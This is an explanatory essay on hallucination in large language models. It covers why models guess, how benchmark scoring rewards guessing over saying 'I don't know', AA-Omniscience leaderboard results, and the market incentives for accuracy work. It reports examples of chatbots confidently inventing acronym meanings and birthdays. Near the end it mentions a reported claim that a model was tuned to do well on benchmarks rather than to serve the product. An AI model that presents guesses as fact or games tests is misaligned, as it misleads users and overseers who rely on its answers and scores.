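# Hallucination and Factual Reliability as AI Safety Work That the Market Rewards

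## What hallucination is, and when safety work pays for itself

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do tools for lawyers, doctors, programmers and customer-service departments. The models sometimes state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Reducing hallucination is part of AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm, and people often cite it as the part that companies have a clear business reason to do.

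On 11 November 2025, a team from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and Claude's answer doesn't fit the letters. A diagram in the paper includes "Production Guild of Great Britain", evidently the meaning the team had in mind. None of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

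A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A short story written on request is false but doesn't count, because it isn't presented as fact. Nor does "my best guess is a trade body, but I'm not sure", which is presented as a guess. The definition includes unsupported statements because a model can be right by chance. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and names a date anyway, it will be right about once in 365 tries, but that correct answer is as unsupported as the wrong ones.

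Definitions of hallucination differ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses "plausible but false statements". In the research preprint behind it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) mention a common alternative, which counts any output not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of that alternative in *HalluLens*. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 "When was the latest Summer Olympics?", it might answer Tokyo, 2021. That is false, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues count it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. The distinction is useful to engineers, because fixing outdated knowledge requires newer information, while fixing invented answers may require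 the model to decline to answer. It is less useful to customers, who get a wrong answer in both cases. Since the question here is what customers suffer and pay for, OpenAI's wider definition fits better.

### Accuracy, abstention, groundedness and calibration

Factual accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". For example, one question in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is wrong. "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" is an abstention. Only "24.8" adds to the model's accuracy, so abstaining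 scores the same as answering incorrectly.

Jackson and colleagues therefore report two further numbers. Their hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, abstentions included. Their net score, which they call the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Three invented models, each facing 100 questions, show how far apart the numbers can drift:

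| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 100% | −20 |
| Careful | 36 | 14 | 50 | 36% | 22% | 22 |
| Expert | 98 | 2 | 0 | 98% | 100% | 96 |

The guesser scores higher on accuracy than the careful model but makes more than four times as many false statements. The expert has the same hallucination rate as the guesser because the rate measures how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't have the right answer. The rate is easy to misread as the chance that any given answer is false, which is 2% for the expert.

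*KGHaluBench* (2026), another hallucination test, warns that a model that abstains too often stops being useful. It recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user where to find reliable information. The reply about coal coke partly does this, since it mentions a table. How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call that ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, and they point out that an invented acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A lift-maintenance firm and a quiz site could therefore reasonably want models that abstain at different rates.

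Groundedness is agreement between an answer and the documents the model was given, whether or not those documents are true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an ungrounded summary, in which the model says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. In an example from Bang and colleagues, the user gives the model a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The answer "Mars" is grounded but false. Bang and colleagues class "Paris" as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place there. A chatbot that faithfully repeats an outdated refund policy from its documents is also grounded but wrong.

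Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues make the usual comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, if a calibrated model claims 70% confidence on 200 answers, about 140 of them should be right. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on three days in ten in her town, she can say "30%" every morning and be calibrated, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration does give users a reason to check some answers and leave others alone.

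(Honesty, in the sense of saying what one's own internal information supports, is a different property again from being right. A model can be sincerely mistaken. Why models guess in the first place is partly a matter of statistics, since one-off facts leave no pattern to learn, and partly a matter of tests that give no credit for "I don't know".)

### Who collects the value of a fix

Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, made the business case for accuracy in a conversation at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) published in June. She said that Anthropic's business customers don't wish Claude would hallucinate more. Until pretty recently, she said, safety and good business "were just 100% in alignment", because businesses are averse to risk and dislike unpredictable tools. But she added that capabilities now grow so fast that the two come into conflict over time,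 and that Anthropic had held back a model that its customers very much wanted but that had dangerous hacking abilities.

The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer is the firm or professional that uses the model in their own work or product. Suppose a developer sells a letting assistant with two faults to 1,000 landlords, who are the deployers. The assistant sometimes misstates the legal notice period, which costs the average landlord $100 a year in failed filings, or $100,000 in all. It also sometimes confuses applicants who share a name, and reports one person's debts as another's. The applicants who miss out on a flat as a result lose $100,000 a year between them, but the landlords let to the next person on the list and lose nothing. Fixing each fault would cost the developer $60,000 a year.

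Each landlord would pay up to $100 to have the bad notice periods fixed. If the developer can raise its price by $70, it takes in $70,000, spends $60,000, and makes the repair. Fixing the confusion of names wouldn't let it raise the price at all, because the confusion leaves no landlord worse off, so it would lose the $60,000. Yet the two repairs are equally worthwhile for everyone taken together, since each prevents $100,000 of harm at a cost of $60,000.

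Economists call the amount that the paying company can collect its private return. Here it is $70,000 on the notice periods and nothing on the names. The private return can be too small to justify a repair even when all the harm falls on customers. If the landlords had bargained the price rise down to $50, the developer would have left the first fault in place as well, although its customers valued the repair at $100,000. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. The agencies may then add training of their own before they compete for travellers. Accidents hurt only the agencies,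 so the developer profits from safety only through the fee, and it has already paid for the training when it negotiates that fee. Because it bears the full cost of its training but gets only part of the gain, it may spend too little. The agencies tend to spend more than would be best for their combined profits, probably because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

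The loss to the misidentified applicants is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this kind of loss for security breaches at firms that deploy AI. If a breach has probability *p* and costs the firm *L*, the firm expects to lose *p* × *L*, while society expects to lose (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *e* is the outsiders' loss for every dollar the firm loses. When *e* is 1, the firm bears half the total loss, and in the extreme case of the names fault, it bears none.

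This gap can change. If a court made the developer compensate the applicants, their loss would become the developer's, and a bad enough newspaper story might have some of the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the harms of AI to pollution in that society may bear them, but it also says that releasing risky models could damage a company's reputation, and that this may be a stronger motive in the long run than short-term competition would suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), incentives are weaker where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An applicant who never learns why the landlord turned her down, for example, is unlikely to sue.

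Some benefits also go beyond what a company can keep to itself. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Published research is the standard example. If the developer of the letting assistant publishes a training method that reduces false answers in any model, every rival's customers benefit, and the developer earns nothing from that. Some companies publish anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the company's safety research openly and regards it as a public good. But companies motivated only by private return would publish too little. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) applies the same idea to users, treating a population's ability to check AI systems' answers as a public good. Someone who lets a machine do her thinking may consider her own loss of skill, but she hardly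 considers the loss to everybody who relied on people like her to spot mistakes.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large, hard-to-reverse harm, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of control over AI systems. When Daniela Amodei explained what Anthropic means by safety, she listed chemical, biological and cyber weapons as "the big stuff" and included child safety and misinformation in the same answer. The word "safety" covers all of these, which is part of why people so easily treat the business case for accuracy as a business case for safety in general.

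Companies have a weaker financial incentive to prevent rare catastrophes. Take a company worth $10 billion whose model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners can't lose more than the company, so their own expected loss is at most $10 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $100 million a year would prevent far more harm than it cost, but the owners would lose money on it. Customers have little reason to pay for it either, since the harm would fall mostly on other people and no single customer's purchase would prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that for many AI firms the most pressing threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, rather than liability for an event that is by definition rare and uncertain.

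### The claim in six premises

Six things must be true for hallucination work to count as safety work that the market pays for, and therefore to deserve a place in a plan for avoiding the worst outcomes.

1. False answers can be measured and reduced. This would be wrong if better test scores came only from models learning the tests, or if nothing developers tried made a difference.
2. False answers cost the people who use the product. Against this would count proof that users catch nearly all errors cheaply before acting on them, or that the losses land mainly on strangers, as with the misidentified applicants.
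3. Buyers pay for fewer of them. If customers with a real choice kept picking the cheaper, faster or more self-assured model over the more accurate one, this premise would fail.
4. The spending works. Years of heavy investment with no fall in errors in the products people actually use would refute it, even if some technique did well in a laboratory.
5. The gains also lower catastrophic risk. They don't if a model that never misstates a fact is just as ready to help with a weapon, or to act against its instructions, as one that misstates them all the time.
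6. Outside money adds something. A grant's counterfactual contribution is what it brings about beyond what would have happened anyway, and this premise fails if companies would have done the same work about as soon without the grant.

People already disagree about the third premise. If Anyone Builds It's *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, a web page by writers whose main worry is human extinction, assumes that fixing hallucinations "would be quite lucrative". Tangermann's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports the opposite opinion from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who argues that the AI industry has no economic incentive to fix them. The If Anyone Builds It page also recognizes that the financial incentive could support either of two conclusions about the fourth premise. With so many people working on the problem, a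 solution may be close, or the problem's persistence despite their work may be a sign that it's unusually stubborn.

The third and sixth premises are also in tension. The more reliably buyers pay for accuracy, the more of the work companies will do on their own, and the less a grant can add. Both premises can hold only if some useful work brings little return to the company that does it, like the repair that would have spared the misidentified applicants or the method that helps every rival's customers. Before funding that work, a donor would need to know whether it reduces catastrophic risk.

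## Why models guess, and how tests reward guessing

The first premise, that developers can measure and reduce false answers, depends partly on why models give them. The fullest explanation so far comes from Kalai and colleagues, who published a preprint in September 2025 and the paper in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that learning from text leads a model to state some falsehoods even if the text contains none. Later training could remove most of these, but developers judge their models on tests where a guess scores better than "I don't know".

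### Errors from error-free text

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word of its training text. The resulting base model produces plausible text but isn't yet very useful as an assistant. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it follow instructions and to try to stop it from making things up.

Some false output comes from falsehoods in the training text, since a model trained on a conspiracy theory may repeat it. Kalai and colleagues ask whether a base model would still produce falsehoods if its training text were entirely true. A model could avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting sentences from its training text. But such a model would predict new text very poorly, and pretraining improves prediction.

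Their argument compares writing statements with checking them. Imagine a true-or-false quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and the other half are plausible falsehoods, drawn at random. Any language model can take the quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods in all, count the model as answering "true" when it gives a statement a probability above 1/*E*, and "false" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

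share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of quiz answers that are wrong) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than *E* because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the cut-off and the share of the model's output that does. Pretraining keeps *δ* small, which is a weak form of calibration. If a model put too much of its output above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and pretraining readily finds such simple improvements.

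The factor of 2 is easiest to see for falsehoods that the model rates too highly. Falsehoods fill half the quiz, so each one makes up 1/(2*E*) of it. If the model gives a falsehood a probability above 1/*E*, it gets that quiz question wrong and also produces the falsehood with that probability when it writes, which is more than twice the falsehood's weight in the quiz. True statements that the model rates too low lead to false output less directly. When *δ* is small, the model draws about as much of its output from below the cut-off as the training text does. The true statements below the cut-off have a combined probability of at most *V*/*E*, because each has a probability of 1/*E* or less, so falsehoods must make up the rest of the output from below the cut-off.

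For the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If people who write about birthdays always give a date, a model with no information predicts best by giving each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks every date false and gets half the quiz wrong. The lower bound on its error rate is then 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

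Kalai and colleagues estimate how many questions are like this from the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which they call the singleton rate. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could memorise the facts that appeared once and still make these errors, because the singleton rate is only used to estimate how many questions concern facts that never appeared.

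The 20% figure leaves out two terms that the full theorem subtracts, 2/364 and a correction of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the correction is almost 12 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. With 100 million, the correction is about 1.5 points and the minimum is 18%. Nobody could prove a much higher minimum, because the supplement from Kalai and colleagues describes a simple learner whose error rate is close to the singleton rate. This learner memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

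That learner also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. A model that imitates text says "I don't know" about as often as the writers did, but the writers said it based on what they knew, not on what the model knows.

Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in their training data. By contrast, the OpenAI preprint describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

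Kalai and colleagues attribute other errors to faults in the model rather than gaps in its information. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and got the count right. An older example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which chose each word from the two before it. After "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model chooses the next word using only "out of". If sentences like this begin with "he" and "she" equally often, it will write the wrong pronoun at least half the time.

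Invented references also seem to fit this explanation better than the birthday one. A book or article usually appears many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet references are a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The singleton rate is only a minimum for the hallucination rate, which can be much higher.

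### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI's preprint argues that only base models must hallucinate, although some writers have concluded from results like these that all language models always will. It describes a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer what it can, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem because the system abstains far more often than human writers do, which makes its *δ* large.

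The example shows that a system without hallucinations is possible, but such a system isn't much use. The preprint also cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, which shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. An assistant that never invents anything would probably have to withhold some answers it would have got right. The better it can tell its knowledge from its guesses, the fewer it would have to withhold.

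There is some evidence that models have the information they need for this. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, and less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which developers reward the outputs they want. So post-training may not be making full use of something the base model already had. (Techniques for teaching models to abstain come later.)

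The theory also relies on simplified assumptions about the data. Real facts aren't all random and independent, people can phrase the same fact in many ways, and users don't ask questions in the proportions found in the training text. Kalai and colleagues answer that errors in the text, multiple phrasings and unfamiliar questions should all increase hallucination, so their minimum rate should still hold. They say experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Independence is a stronger assumption, because when facts follow a pattern, a model may infer an answer it never read.

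### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is 10% sure of a date can expect 0.1 points for naming it and 0 for saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right. How much this matters in practice depends on how many tests are scored this way.

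"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, mostly drawn from leaderboards consulted in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included exam-style tests of science and mathematics, a programming test called SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so even there an honest "I don't know" could score below an invented answer.

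Humanity's Last Exam also measures how well calibrated models are, but a calibration score doesn't show how often a model is wrong. A model that reported 0% confidence in every answer would get a perfect calibration score if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible score if they were all right.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead and hides the fact that it made nearly four times as many false statements.

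The traditional remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which Kalai and colleagues call the threshold *t*. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain. (The preprint from OpenAI gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. The *Nature* version has 3.)

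Under this rule, the invented guesser, with 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, scores 40 − 180 = −140. The careful model, with 36 right and 14 wrong, scores −6, and the expert scores 92. Only the expert scores higher than a model that abstains from all 100 questions, which gets 0. The careful model was right on 72% of the questions it attempted, just short of the 75% needed to break even.

Indian entrance exams for engineering and medicine deduct marks for wrong answers, or have done, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and the candidates know the rules. Most earlier hallucination tests applied their penalties without including them in the prompt, so models couldn't adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues propose printing the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. With *L* = 1, for instance, the question would state that a wrong answer loses a point and include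 an instruction to abstain if the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the instruction would be to make a best guess.

Stating the penalty also removes a dispute about what the penalty should be. If the question doesn't mention the scoring, a cautious model scores higher under a heavy penalty and one that guesses more scores higher under a light penalty, with no neutral way to choose between them. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every penalty by guessing or abstaining as instructed. GPT-5-mini could do at least some of this. When the researchers told it and o4-mini that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

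### An experiment with four leading models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of scoring would affect a developer's incentive to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces hallucination. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then compares the two answers. It gives the first answer if they agree and says "I don't know" if they disagree. This reduces hallucination because invented answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next, as the three birthdays did.

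They applied the check to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table gives results per 100 questions, without the check and then with it. The first two columns of figures come from questions that didn't mention scoring. The numbers of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score when told there is no penalty | Score when told *L* = 1 |
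|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also removed some correct answers from every model, because a model sometimes answers a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the check. But under open rubrics, it improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9.

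Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for the zero-penalty column the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed. The accuracy gain in that column therefore came from a second look at the answers, not from abstaining. At penalties of 1 and above, the check improved scores even without the open rubric. When the questions didn't mention scoring and answers were scored at *L* = 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 and Grok 4's from 2 to 21.

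Open rubrics add a way for a cautious model to avoid losing on accuracy. The comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini is cleaner evidence of this than the table. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same effect. Without the check, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess.

All four models also remained overconfident. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by always abstaining, even though the question stated what an abstention was worth. With one exception among the cases tested, the models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake therefore doesn't guarantee that it will weigh that penalty properly.

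### Objections to blaming the tests

The theory predicts that developers who want high scores will train models to guess. The experiment doesn't establish whether leaderboards have had that effect, because it didn't retrain any models or observe developers' decisions. GPT-5-mini counts against the strong version of the claim. OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, so accuracy can't have been the only thing that mattered. The paper discloses that three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI. Its heavy emphasis on public tests is convenient for a developer, because developers also choose their own training goals.

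Companies do advertise accuracy, though. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3, which used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, a use the test's makers did not intend. They also argue, reasonably, that one good hallucination test would not be enough. Developers could stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly" by adding a single test, because dropping the word would not lower its scores on other tests. But if a model stops guessing, its score falls on almost every other test. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 noted that AI researchers had not widely adopted hallucination benchmarks.

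Web search reduces hallucination because a model that can look things up has less need to guess, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. The argument about scoring applies to any system, including one with search. When a search finds nothing useful, a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing. Search also doesn't help much with counting letters. According to OpenAI's summary, accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever the size of the model, because some real questions have no available answer.

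Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics make a test less like real use, because ordinary users hardly ever state how sure they want a model to be. The OpenAI preprint suggests putting the scoring in the system message, which contains standing instructions that users don't usually see. A deployer could also set a threshold for its own product there. Someone would still need to check that the model follows the instruction, and the results at high penalties are discouraging.

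Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained also leaves out hedged answers, such as "Probably the 1840s, but check", and ignores how serious an error is. The theory counts a 500-word biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one that is invented throughout, though the first is a less serious failure. The right penalty depends on the task as well as the size of the harm. When they launched AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues argued that a model should never make up factual information, but that an attempt that might fail is useful in some other work, such as writing new software features. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

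### Measuring guesses in the market

AA-Omniscience matters here because it is a test with a penalty that buyers can consult and companies compete on. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained responses, the three measures from Jackson and colleagues are, in symbols:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
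- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so a model gains from answering only when it is more than 50% sure. The test nearly has an open rubric. Before each question, the model is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. But as Jackson and colleagues describe the instruction, it doesn't include the size of the penalty.

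An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources in 42 subjects, including law, health and software, and discards any that are ambiguous or too easy. For example, it turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a 2020 Privy Council case, so that only one answer would be right. Models answer without web search, and another model marks the answers. Because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that leading models find difficult, the error rates are much higher than a user would see on everyday questions.

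At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had net scores above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, having answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, against 48% for Claude. For GPT-5, that works out to wrong answers on about 49% of the questions. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation of the measure. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

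In an updated ranking from Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy as of April 2026, 57%, but a net score of only 20, because the score subtracts the 37% of questions it answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 86%. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports almost the same rate, 85.53%, with the model on a slightly lower reasoning setting. It also confirms a rate of 36.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a net score of 26, and gives 49.87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest net score, 33. A model's accuracy and share of wrong answers can be calculated from its net score and hallucination rate, so the table can include all three models. Its figures are per 100 questions and rounded.

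| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score at *L* = 0 | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 57 | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 46 | 26 | −14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 55 | 33 | −11 |

GPT-5.5 got 11 more questions right than Claude Opus 4.7 and 17 more wrong. In effect it made 28 extra guesses and was right on 39% of them. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, GPT-5.5 scores 57 − 37*L* and Claude scores 46 − 20*L*. They tie at *L* = 11/17, or about 0.65. GPT-5.5 is the better choice of the two when the penalty is lower than that, and Claude is when it's higher. The penalty may well be lower for brainstorming quiz questions that someone will check anyway, but it's hard to think of a medical or legal use where it would be. Gemini got only about two fewer answers right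 than GPT-5.5 and 15 fewer wrong, so it overtakes GPT-5.5 at a penalty of roughly a tenth of a point.

The column for *L* = 3 applies a heavier penalty to the behaviour measured in April. A model that knew about the penalty might have abstained more, so the column doesn't show the best each model could do. Still, with *L* = 3, a customer would have been better off with no answers than with the full set of answers from any of these models on questions this hard.

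None of this is visible from the hallucination rate alone. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the list from Jackson and colleagues was 1%, for a model called MiniCPM5-1B. The "1B" means it has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns, which is very few by current standards. A model that small can't know the answers to many expert questions. A rate of 1% means it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 99% of the questions it didn't get right, so it evidently declined nearly everything. Claude 4.5 Haiku was a less extreme case in 2025. It had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, for a net score of roughly −6.

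The three measures have had different winners every time:

| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| November 2026 (version 1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

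The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised test, so it isn't comparable with the others. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, though Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 43 to 46. The rise in the top score from 44 to 54 therefore doesn't measure two months' progress.

The comparison between November 2025 and September 2026 is fairer, and the improvement is large. OpenAI's models improved both by getting more questions right and by abstaining instead of guessing. GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 gave about 37 because it got more questions right, but it was no more likely to abstain when it lacked the right answer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, and so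 gave about 19 wrong answers. At GPT-5.5's hallucination rate it would have given about 32, so most of the improvement over GPT-5.5 came from abstaining.

Google took this further with Gemini 4 Argon. At its launch Argon got 51% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, or about 7 wrong answers per 100. Its net score was about 44, the same as Astra's, but it gave less than half as many wrong answers and 12 fewer correct ones. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's hallucination rate as 54%, which would add one wrong answer.) A buyer that loses more from a wrong answer than it gains from a right one should therefore prefer Argon. Argon's hallucination rate on the revised test was 4%, and it isn't clear whether the new questions explain the drop.

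Press coverage has confused net score with hallucination rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because of its net score of 54, and suggested that the lowest hallucination score could be a significant selling point. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, nearly three times Argon's. Its net score was higher because it answered more questions correctly, with about 59% right and 5% wrong. Whether customers punish guessing has to be judged from evidence on what businesses pay for.

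Better scores would mean little if models had only memorised the test. Tom's Hardware France reports that two people told Bloomberg that Google's engineers might have tuned Argon to do well on benchmarks at the expense of the product. AA-Omniscience allows a partial check for memorisation, because Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. A model that had learned the published questions should do better on those. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions of version 1.1, the scores were almost identical, averaging 0.2 points higher on the private questions. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, but developers may still have trained models to abstain on short factual questions like these, and the habit may disappear in a long report or a conversation.

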